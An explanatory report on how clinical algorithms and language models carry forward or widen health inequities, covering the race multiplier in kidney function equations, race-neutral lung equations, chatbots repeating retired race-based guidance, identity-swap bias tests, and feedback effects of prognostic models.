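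The team reports extremely small *p*-values for these differences, but the sample was small. If the test images had the same racial mix as the full Stanford collection, only about 36 came from Black patients, and fewer of those showed any one disease. The study is good evidence that a model can match experts' accuracy and still be less fair than they are, but weaker evidence of how large the difference is. The team tested the model before any attempt to correct it.

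A flaw can be corrected only if someone is able to look for it. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the algorithm's bias to its label because they had its inputs, its predictions and data on the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get all of these for a commercial product.

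## How models preserve outdated medical practice

The care-management algorithm had a poor label from the start, because cost was never a good measure of need. A model trained on records that followed the accepted medicine of their time can also keep recommending a practice that doctors have since abandoned. This is a form of concept shift, since doctors would now make a different decision for the same patient. It raises an equity problem when the old practice put one group at a disadvantage.

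Suppose doctors used to refer 20% of patients with a certain test result to a specialist, and a new guideline raised this to 60%. A model trained on six years of records from before the change and two years from after it will learn a referral rate of 30%. Adding more years of records from after the change would bring the figure closer to 60%, but it could not fix the cost label.

Some abandoned practices may have been wrong from the start, as critics say of the use of race in kidney function equations. But the profession dropped race from these equations at a known date, so researchers can identify which records the old practice affected.

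### The race multiplier in kidney equations

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute. It is hard to measure directly, so laboratories calculate an estimate (eGFR) from creatinine, age and sex. The first widely used equation, published in 1999, also included race. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* quotes the reason its developers gave: "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Muscle produces creatinine, so the equation attributed part of a Black patient's creatinine to greater muscle mass and gave a higher estimate of kidney function. A nephrologist interviewed by HCPLive (2026) traces the adjustment to studies that had found higher creatinine levels in people who identified as Black.

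A 2009 equation for estimating kidney function from creatinine multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The multiplier would raise an estimate of 18 to 20.9. In the United States, an adult who is not on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant only when the estimate is 20 or less. A Black patient whose estimate was raised to 20.9 would therefore not qualify, while a white patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine would.

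The multiplier had this effect on every Black patient whose unadjusted estimate was between about 17.3 and 20. If such a patient's estimate fell by 2 points a year, the multiplier would delay the start of waiting time by about 16 months.

In 2021 a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function without using race. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group that had already dropped race from its calculation, the change reclassified one in three Black patients, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*.

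The argument for keeping the multiplier was that it made estimates more accurate. If Black people have higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function, an equation that ignores race will underestimate their function on average and overestimate everyone else's. The new equation gives lower estimates for Black patients and slightly higher ones for others, so some white patients reach the limit of 20 later than they would have under the old one. Lower estimates can also lead doctors to reduce or withhold drugs that the kidneys clear.

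The race multiplier in the old equation for kidney function applies a group average to every Black patient, including those with little muscle. That average may not hold in other countries. *Critical analysis of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* reports that Brazilian researchers disputed whether the correction suited their population, in which most people have both European and African ancestry. A small average error matters most near an eligibility threshold, where the old equation's errors kept people from a transplant.

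### Waiting time returned to Black patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant list, banned race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022. In January 2023, it told every kidney transplant programme to look for candidates whom the old equation had delayed. Programmes had a year to review their whole waiting lists, and they must still assess each new candidate. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes these changes.

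Under the rules in OPTN (2025), a candidate qualifies if the network's records list them as Black or African American and documents show an estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less if race had not been used in the calculation. The programme then asks the network to backdate the candidate's waiting time to the earlier date. One woman interviewed by Good Morning America had her start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

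By July 2023, more than 6,100 candidates had received extra waiting time, according to UNOS's *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* (2023). HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* summarises the most recent total, from a study by Khazanchi and colleagues, in which 21,119 candidates gained 51,061 years of waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years and the average about 2.4, so some people gained far more than the typical candidate.

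The correction also appears to have led to more transplants. The study estimated about five more for every 1,000 listings of Black patients, according to the American Kidney Fund. It was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the transplant system could account for some of the increase. In ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, the commentator Garimella notes that transplants for other groups did not fall as a result, but getting onto the list remains the main obstacle. The policy can't help patients whose doctors saw an estimate of 20.9 and never referred them.

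A policy meant to undo the use of race also depends on good records, because it has to use race to identify the people who were harmed. In 2025 the OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee proposed that programmes keep written procedures for confirming each candidate's race and searching for old test results.

### Why deleting race from a model is not enough

The transplant network could correct waiting times because the old creatinine results still existed. Organ Donation Alliance (2023) lists the documents a programme can submit, including a new estimate calculated from an old result. A developer can recalculate a model's inputs in the same way, but many models also learn from doctors' decisions, which nobody can recalculate.

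Suppose doctors referred 60% of patients with a kidney function estimate of 20 or less for a transplant assessment, and 10% of those with a higher estimate. Suppose also that 30% of the patients whose estimate was 18 before any race adjustment were Black. The race multiplier raised the Black patients' estimates above 20, so doctors referred 10% of them and 60% of the others. A model trained on these referrals without race as an input would predict a referral rate of 45% for everyone in this group. Under the new equation, which has no race multiplier, doctors would refer 60% of both Black and other patients, so the model's prediction would be too low for all of them. If the model also had an input associated with race, such as postcode, it could learn part of the old difference and predict a rate below 45% for Black patients.

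Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, that removing race from a model is not enough, because historically biased data have a lasting influence.

### Lung function and the two-way effects of removing race

Race adjustment also made Black patients' lungs appear healthier. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and doctors compare the result with the volume expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Many equations for calculating the expected volume lowered it for Black people. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) traces one such correction, a factor of 1.132, to a 1974 study of asbestos workers. If a man blows out 2.9 litres and the expected volume is 3.6 litres, his result is 81% of expected. Dividing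 the expected volume by 1.132 reduces it to 3.18 litres and raises his result to 91%.

In 2023 the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society recommended a single set of equations, GLI-Global, for patients of every race. When researchers applied it to a group of Black and white patients in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the number of Black patients whose results indicated restriction, a reduced lung volume, rose by nearly 40%. The test now indicated more severe impairment for more than a fifth of Black patients.

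A worse result helps people in some situations and harms them in others.

| Decision | Likely effect of a worse test result |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis and treatment of lung disease | Earlier |
| Lung transplant | Higher priority |
| Disability benefits | Higher payment |
| Surgery for lung cancer | Doctors may rule it out |
| Firefighting and similar jobs | The applicant may fail the medical test |
| Insurance | Higher premium |

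In 1978, US safety regulators required race adjustment in lung tests of cotton workers so that employers would not reject Black applicants because their lung volumes were lower on average.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi explain the trade-off as a conflict between fairness criteria. Race-specific equations give each group about the same distribution of scores, so similar shares of each group fall below a job's cut-off, as demographic parity requires. With race-averaged equations, a given score carries about the same risk of illness or death whatever the patient's race, which is closer to calibration within groups. If average lung volumes differ between groups and volume predicts death equally well in each, no score can have both properties. It's reasonable to prefer similar risk at a given score in a clinic and similar pass rates in a hiring test, which suggests that the two should not use the same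 equation.

The race-averaged equations also implicitly assume that a certain share of the gap in average lung volume between Black and white Americans is damage. Some of the gap comes from harmful exposures such as pollution, and a doctor should treat that part as damage, but the rest may be harmless. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that GLI-Global counts 62% of the gap as damage, while earlier research by their group attributed 26% to social conditions. If the lower figure is right, the new equations classify some healthy Black people as impaired. However, the 26% estimate comes from survey data, and the true share could be higher because of exposures that the survey did not record.

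Supporters of the change to race-neutral equations point out that race-adjusted ones predict illness and death no better, as *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reports. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bad equation can predict death better than either kind. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a deliberately bad equation that expected the same lung volume from everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. It predicted death within ten years with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for the race-neutral GLI-Global equation and 0.604 for the race-specific equations. Lung volume falls with age, so the bad equation probably did well because it gave older people lower scores.

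Medical societies disagree about whether to remove race from clinical tools. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties have moved away from race-based tools. But the societies responsible for the chest surgery and osteoporotic fracture risk calculators kept race, arguing that the accuracy lost by removing it would be unfair to underserved patients. Patients are divided too. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 40% preferred the race-specific lung equations and 28% preferred the race-averaged ones.

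In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) argue that the field should re-examine decisions that depend on fixed thresholds. For example, an employer could test whether an applicant can do the job instead of relying on a percentage of expected lung volume.

### Chatbots and retired guidance

Language models learn from large collections of text, which include old guidelines and textbooks. For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked the chatbots ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each. Every chatbot gave some answers that contained discredited claims about race. When asked how to calculate eGFR, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race even though the question did not mention it, and some of their answers justified this with false claims about muscle mass. The chatbots gave race-based answers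 about lungs only when the question specified a Black patient.

The kidney answers were about two years out of date. The lung answers were less serious errors, because the American Thoracic Society had changed its guidance only in April 2023 and the tests began in May. No recent change in guidance explains the chatbots' false claims that Black people have thicker skin.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how strongly three models, in versions from 2023 and 2024, still applied the kidney multiplier. They invented 20,000 patients with random combinations of age, sex, creatinine and race (Black or white), and asked each model to estimate every patient's kidney function. They fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 equation to the answers to find each model's implied multiplier for Black patients. The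 last column of the table applies that multiplier to a patient who would otherwise have an estimate of 18.

| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | Estimate of 18 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

GPT-4 almost exactly reproduced the retired eGFR multiplier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded it. Gemini's result shows that the error was avoidable even then. All three models are now old, and a well-designed clinical tool would calculate eGFR with the current formula instead of using a language model to estimate it.

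In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which a medical guideline had changed. Each question included both the current and the outdated advice as options. GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time, while some smaller models chose the outdated advice in about a quarter of cases. Accuracy declined steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. The researchers suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text because other authors have had less time to cite them.

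Outdated advice can be hard to spot because the evidence behind it was once valid. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. European urologists removed it from their 2025 guideline after it lost its US approval for urinary tract cancers. A model could still recommend it and cite real studies in support.

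### Whether current guidelines fix the fault

Letting a model look up current guidelines may not make its answers more accurate. Guan, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 access to two sets of search tools. GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance rose by 5.6 points with one set but fell by 3.2 with the other. GPT-4.1's changed by about 1 point in either direction. In one failure the team examined, the model had retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that appeared to conflict with it.

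Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 real guideline revisions. They gave the models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, so the models did not have to find that evidence themselves. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised that the advice had changed in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6%, but included every part of the revision in only 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%.

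Most of these incomplete answers left out a detail, such as a condition on who should get the treatment, rather than repeating old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced this to 4.3% but barely changed the share of complete answers. Omissions can still be serious. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically wrong.

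GPT-5 helped build this test and graded the answers, which could have introduced errors. However, the clinicians found a similar gap between recognising a change and applying it in full. The two studies suggest that outdated advice is uncommon when a model is given the right guideline, but that automatic search does not reliably find that guideline. Neither study examined race-based guidance separately, so they do not show whether the newest models still apply the kidney multiplier.

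### The case for discarding old data

A more drastic remedy is to train only on data from after the practice changed, which removes the old decisions. In the referral example, a model trained only on patients seen under the new equation would learn the correct rate of 60%. But a hospital has no such data on the day of the change, and it has little for years afterwards, especially about small groups.

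Suppose a hospital treats 2,000 kidney patients a year, a tenth of them Black, and 5% of patients in each group develop kidney failure. Ten years of records contain 100 Black patients with kidney failure, and the last two years contain 20. If a model detects 60% of these cases, the margin of error for that figure is about 10 percentage points using all ten years and 21 points using only the last two. For the other patients, the margin rises only from about 3 points to 7. Discarding the older records would remove the same fraction of data from both groups, but the hospital could no longer tell whether the model worked acceptably for Black patients.

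Discarding all the old data is often unnecessary, because a change in practice affects only some of it. A creatinine result from 2015 is just as useful once someone recalculates the kidney function estimate. The race-averaged lung function equations also use the same data as the earlier equations, reweighted so that each of four racial groups counts equally. Reweighting could not correct flaws in the data, however. Investigators at some sites had assigned a single race to every participant, and all the data on Black people came from the United States.

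Discarding old text would also remove knowledge that a language model needs to interpret old records. A Black patient's eGFR of 20.9 in a note from 2019 may correspond to about 18 without the multiplier, and a model needs the old equation to account for this. Current models already perform poorly on outdated guidance. When Guan, Jin and colleagues asked about the earlier version of a guideline instead of the current one, accuracy was between a quarter and just over half as high. Labelling old text with its date and status might therefore be better than deleting it, though their study did not test this.

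Records of past clinical decisions are the hardest part of the older training data to salvage. A developer could train the model to predict kidney failure or death instead of referrals, which would keep the older patients in the data. But those outcomes also partly reflect the old practice, because some Black patients died or needed dialysis while the multiplier was delaying their transplants.

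## How a model can widen a gap it learned

A model that only perpetuates an inequity leaves the gap between groups about as large as it was in the training data. Some models amplify the inequity, which means that the gap in their outputs or effects is larger than the one in the data. Measuring amplification requires a baseline, and researchers don't all use the same one.

### Why the baseline matters

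Researchers compare models with their training data, with the decisions clinicians make on their own, and with patients' true need. Their conclusions about the same model can depend on which comparison they use, as in this invented example.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, in the training data | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Treated by today's clinicians without the model | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
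| Recommended for treatment by the model | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| In need of treatment | 50% | 50% | None |

The model widens the 20-point gap in its training data to 25 points. That is still narrower than the 30-point gap in clinicians' decisions today, so a hospital that followed the model's advice would treat the groups more equally than before. Relative to need, the whole 25-point gap is unfair, but the same recommendations could be appropriate if 65% of group A and 40% of group B needed treatment.

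Need is the baseline that matters most to patients, but it is also the hardest to measure, as the care-management algorithm showed.

The usual measure of amplification comes from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to identify the activity in a photograph and the sex of the person doing it. For each activity, they compared each sex's share of the people in the training labels with its share in the model's predictions for new photographs. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the predictions, an amplification of 0.18. The average amplification was 0.05 across 212 activities, and 0.072 across those in which one sex made up more than 70% of the people in the training data.

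The measure of amplification assumes that the new photographs resemble the training ones. In a hospital, dataset shift could widen a gap in the predictions just because the patients had changed. A model that copied biased records exactly would score zero for amplification. Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that adjusts predictions to keep each activity's ratio close to the one in the training data. It cut amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, but it could at best restore the gap in the training data.

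### How a threshold widens a gap

Suppose two groups have the same need for a treatment, but doctors gave it to 60% of group A and 40% of group B. A model that learns only these rates will give every patient in group A a 60% probability of treatment and every patient in group B a 40% probability. These probabilities perpetuate the gap without widening it. But if the software recommends whichever decision was more common for each group, it will recommend treatment for everyone in group A and no one in group B, and the gap will grow from 20 percentage points to 100. If the groups are the same size, group A's share of treated patients rises from 60% to 100%, an amplification of 0.40 on Zhao's measure.

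Training a model for accuracy rewards predicting the more common decision in each group, which matches the records 60% of the time. A model that kept the original gap, by recommending treatment for a random 60% of group A and 40% of group B, would match the records only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Real models use more information about each patient, which weakens the effect but may not remove it. Suppose a third of each group is mildly ill, a third moderately ill and a third severely ill. Doctors treat 10% of mild cases and 90% of severe cases in both groups, but 60% of moderate cases in group A and 40% in group B. Overall, they treat 53% of group A and 47% of group B. A model that learned these rates and used a 50% threshold would recommend treatment for the moderate and severe cases in group A but only the severe cases in group B, or 67% of group A and 33% of group B.

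A threshold can also erase a gap. If doctors had treated 70% of moderate cases in group A and 55% in group B, both rates would be above the 50% threshold, and the model would recommend treatment for every moderate case in both groups. The gap widens when the threshold falls between the two groups' rates.

### Shortcuts and models that are too simple

Removing the patient's group from the inputs does not prevent a model from widening the gap if another input reveals the group. Suppose the two groups are the same size, 90% of group A lives in the north of a city, and 90% of group B lives in the south. If doctors treated 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a model that sees only the area will learn a treatment rate of 58% in the north and 42% in the south. With a 50% threshold, it will recommend treatment for everyone in the north, which means 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The gap grows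 from 20 points in the records to 80 points in the recommendations. Even if the area matched the group for only 70% of patients, the gap would still double to 40 points.

Medical records contain many such clues, including drug names and the way staff describe a complaint. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 indirect details about patients, each in a positive and a negative version. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites that study as evidence that such details can bias a language model's decision about how urgently a patient needs care, known as triage, even without explicit identifiers.

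A model can also create a gap because it is too simple to fit everyone. Suppose that of 1,000 heart attacks, 900 occur in group A and 100 in group B. Chest pain is present in 80% of group A's cases and 50% of group B's, and breathlessness in 50% of group A's and 80% of group B's. If a model can use only one symptom, and both cause the same number of false alarms, it will use chest pain, which detects 770 cases, compared with 530 for breathlessness. Its sensitivity will be 80% in group A and 50% in group B, even if the records are correct and doctors diagnosed both groups equally well. A model that used both symptoms could avoid most of this gap.

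In *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, researchers report some evidence of this from their own work on models that read clinical notes. Models that kept the structure of a patient's notes and hospital visits were more accurate and treated racial groups more equally. Models that read the record as undifferentiated text were more prone to racial disparities or tended to predict the most common outcome.

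### Changing only the patient's identity

Companies rarely publish their language models' training data, so outside researchers can't easily compare it with the models' outputs. Researchers instead give a model the same clinical case several times and change only the patient's stated identity. Because the clinical details stay the same, the patient's need should too, unless identity is medically relevant. A consistent difference in the answers is evidence that the model treats patients with the same need differently, but it doesn't show whether the model amplified a gap in its training data or only perpetuated it.

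Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in emergency medicine and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Nine language models gave more than 1.7 million recommendations on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Half the cases were real and half were synthetic. One version was a control with no stated identity, TechTarget reports. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) describes the study's two baselines, one derived from physicians and the other from each model's answers to the control version.

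*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises results showing that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The largest effect was for LGBTQIA+ groups, for whom the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often. The models also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Extra care can harm patients, since an unnecessary invasive procedure exposes them to risk without any benefit.

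*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same benchmark to OpenEvidence, a language model that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. The test used 100 cases and 20 identity labels, again with the no-identity version as the baseline. Recommendations for triage, tests and treatment were consistent across the labels, but those for mental health screening were not. OpenEvidence recommended screening in 9% of responses when the case stated no identity, in 22% to 24% when the patient was transgender, and in 78% to 87% when the patient was homeless. Some of this difference may be justified if homeless patients have more untreated mental illness, but the test can't determine how much.

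In *mFARM*, Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on records from the Boston hospital. The models decided whether a patient needed emergency treatment (1,020 test cases) and whether to prescribe opioids (273 cases). Each case had 12 versions, covering four races and three gender categories, plus one that stated neither. The team compared the answers for each group with those for the version without an identity and with the average for the other groups. They combined five measures into a fairness score, where 1 is perfect.

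With full clinical details, the models scored 0.47 to 0.92 on emergency treatment and 0.67 to 0.80 on opioids. When the prompt gave only the patient's age and main complaint, they scored 0 to 0.33 on emergency treatment and 0.17 to 0.23 on opioids. This drop is consistent with the threshold examples, in which a model relies more on group differences when it has less information about a patient's illness.

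One of the five measures checks for erratic predictions, which an average can hide. In an example from Adappanavar and colleagues, the patients are clinically identical, but the model gives those in group A probabilities from 68% to 72% and those in group B probabilities from 45% to 95%. Both groups average 70%. With a threshold of 60%, all four patients in group A would receive treatment, but only two of the four in group B would.

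A model can also get a high fairness score without being useful. Mistral scored 0.92 for fairness on emergency treatment, but it was right only 51% of the time on a test where half the correct answers were "yes". Several of the models tended to give the same answer to every case, which treats all groups equally without helping any of them. After further training on the task, Mistral's accuracy rose to 73% and its fairness score fell to 0.68.

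### Separating bias from noise

Language models may change an answer after any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence without changing the gender, it changed 14.1% of its answers, and chance could explain the difference between the two rates. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect.

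Any study that compares a case stating an identity with one that doesn't has this problem, because the two prompts also differ in wording. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses this design, adding one phrase to each case, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance. The extra text alone could explain a small difference, but a rise from 9% to 78%, as in the OpenEvidence test, is much too large for that to be likely.

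The direction of the changes helps separate bias from noise, because random changes should favour each group about equally often. In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews gave five models 9,346 emergency cases from the Boston hospital, each in a male and a female version with a matching first name. The models rated the urgency of the two versions differently in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate, but its changes disadvantaged women and men almost equally often.

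DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the man and the woman different urgency levels in only 12.0% of cases, but in those cases the woman got the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. The difference went against women in about 8% of all cases and against men in about 4%. When the researchers removed the name, age and gender, the two versions of each case should have become practically identical. The model still gave them different levels in 11.9% of cases, but the differences no longer went against women more often than men. The evidence of bias was therefore almost entirely in the direction of the differences, not in their total number.

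Removing this information reduced the model's agreement with the hospital's own triage decisions, because age matters in triage. Instructing the model to ignore demographics lowered the ratio only from 2.15 to 2.12.

A real model, DeepSeek-V3.1, also looks fair or biased depending on the baseline. It looks biased when its urgency rating for a patient is compared with its rating for the same patient with a different gender. It looks fair when the baseline is hospital admission, although admission is only a proxy for need. Young and Matthews found that among patients the model rated equally urgent, the admission rates for men and women differed by only 1.3 percentage points, well within the study's limit of 3.

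### A test of pain treatment in 17 models

The newest of these tests found very little bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in November 2026, some of them in several configurations. The models rated patients' pain and decided whether to offer opioids in 50 cases written by a clinician and six that the researchers drafted with a language model. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name. The researchers compared the answers with those for the same case with a White man as the patient. They also repeated identical prompts to measure how often the answers changed by chance.

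None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the 50 clinician-written cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. Six differences were significant within a single model's results, and all six favoured Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more, as different models recommended the higher opioid dose for between 6% and 93% of White male patients.

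These models look good compared with clinicians. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. However, more than half of the configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of the White men, which left little room to favour any group. The opioid results were also less precise than the pain rating results. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were small or older, so the test provides little direct evidence about those companies' strongest current models.

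The choice of names can affect the result of a bias test. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but most of that difference came from one of the two names used for White men. The other groups' ratings were 0.13 points higher than those for "Greg Baker" but only 0.01 points higher than those for "Todd Walsh". A study that used only "Greg Baker" might have reported a bias that did not exist.

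The table lists the baseline in each test.

| Test | What changes in the case | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Race, income, housing, sexuality and other labels | Physicians' judgment; the model's answer with no identity |
| *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* | 20 identity labels | OpenEvidence's answer with no identity |
| Adappanavar and colleagues | Race and gender | The model's answer with no identity; the average for other groups |
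| Yang and colleagues, exam questions | Gender | The model's answer to a paraphrase |
| Young and Matthews, triage | Gender and first name | The same case with the other gender; hospital admission |
| Young and Matthews, pain | Race and sex | The same case with a White man; repeats of the same prompt |

### How clinicians respond to biased advice

Biased advice affects patients only if someone acts on it. In the earlier example, doctors treat 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the model recommends treatment for everyone in group A and no one in group B. If doctors follow the advice for a random half of their patients and otherwise decide as before, they will treat 80% of group A and 20% of group B. That gap of 60 points is smaller than the model's 100 but three times the original 20. Ignoring some of the advice at random limits how much the model widens the gap, but to make the gap smaller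 than it was originally, doctors would have to reject the biased recommendations in particular.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise read about mental health emergencies and chose whether to call for medical help or the police. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When given a biased model's recommendations on what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When the biased model's output only flagged a risk, without recommending an action, their decisions remained unbiased.

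The wording of the advice affected whether clinicians passed on the model's bias. A hospital could therefore have its software describe a patient's risk instead of recommending an action, but clinicians who discount a biased flag may also ignore a correct one. The participants were also responding to written scenarios, without the time pressure of a real emergency.

Doctors in the care-management programme appear to have corrected little of the algorithm's bias when they chose whom to enrol. Doctors may also miss bias if they check only a model's recommendation. The researchers who studied OpenEvidence examined 193 of its written explanations and found that the structure and tone of the reasoning differed between groups more than the recommendation did.

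### Whether tests on written cases predict harm

A common objection to identity-swap tests is that they are too artificial to predict harm to real patients. Young and Matthews accept much of this in EQUITRIAGE, acknowledging that their written cases are not the same as triage. A triage nurse also sees how ill the patient looks, how hard they are breathing and whether they can walk. Real medical notes seldom begin by stating a patient's race, and hospital software may give a language model much more information than a short test prompt. In the mFARM tests, models were usually fairer when they had more clinical detail, so a short case may exaggerate bias.

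Written cases can also hide bias. In a pilot for the pain study, the researchers included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their answers. A test with those prompts would have found no bias, because the models were not assessing pain. The main study left out dialect, address and insurance, which can reveal a patient's background in real records.

Comparing a model's advice for real men and women would avoid some of these problems, but the patients would differ in illness as well as identity. Changing only the stated identity is the simplest way to rule out differences in illness. This provides good evidence that a model responds to identity, particularly when the effect is large and consistently favours one group, but much weaker evidence about how many patients would be worse off.

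Some researchers have started to judge identity-swap tests by what later happened to the patients. Young and Matthews describe one such study, by Jarrett and colleagues, of emergency triage. Mentioning a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not. This supports the concern about homeless patients in the OpenEvidence results and agrees with the pain study on race. The study measures the models' advice, not what clinicians do with it. To measure the effect on care, a hospital would have to compare similar patients treated with and without the model and report the results separately for each patient group.

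## How predictions change the outcomes they predict

When clinicians act on a model's advice, they can change what happens to the patient, so the recorded outcome is partly an effect of the prediction. A weather forecast has no effect on the rain, but a forecast that oil will cost $20 more next week can start a rush to buy that raises the price. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) borrow this contrast from the historian Yuval Noah Harari in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, and argue that most prognostic models in intensive care resemble the oil forecast because they are meant to change treatment.

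Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcome it is about. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review the research and credit the term to Perdomo and colleagues. In the usual notation, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

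PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ).

Here *z* is a patient's features and outcome, and ℓ is the error of the prediction for that patient. Ordinary training assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the developer chooses. In performative prediction, the choice of model changes the data, so the model itself causes a dataset shift, often a concept shift.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

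A self-fulfilling prediction leads to decisions that make the predicted outcome more likely. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on earlier records estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as predicted. If ECMO has improved since the training data were collected, nobody finds out that it might now save such patients, and a model retrained on these deaths could lower the estimate to zero.

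A self-defeating prediction prompts treatment that prevents the predicted event. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients with sepsis for dangerously low blood pressure and raises alerts for 100 of them. If staff ignored the alerts, 50 of those 100 would develop it. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 50 cases.

| | If staff ignore the alerts | If staff treat after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, low blood pressure | 50 | 20 |
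| Alert, no low blood pressure | 50 | 80 |
| No alert, low blood pressure | 50 | 50 |
| No alert, no low blood pressure | 850 | 850 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 29% |
| Specificity | 94% | 91% |
| PPV | 50% | 20% |

The model is the same in both columns and 30 patients are better off, but every measure in the table has got worse. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) described this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. Balcarcel and colleagues cite them for the paradox that models that prompt the most successful treatment may appear the least accurate. A hospital relying on these measures could therefore abandon a model that is helping its patients.

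Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published model based on health records. They added treatments for some of the patients the model had flagged and changed some of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones. The measured AUC fell further when the simulated staff intervened more often and when the treatment worked better, although the model's true accuracy stayed constant. In a further simulation, when the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40% and the measured PPV by about 65%.

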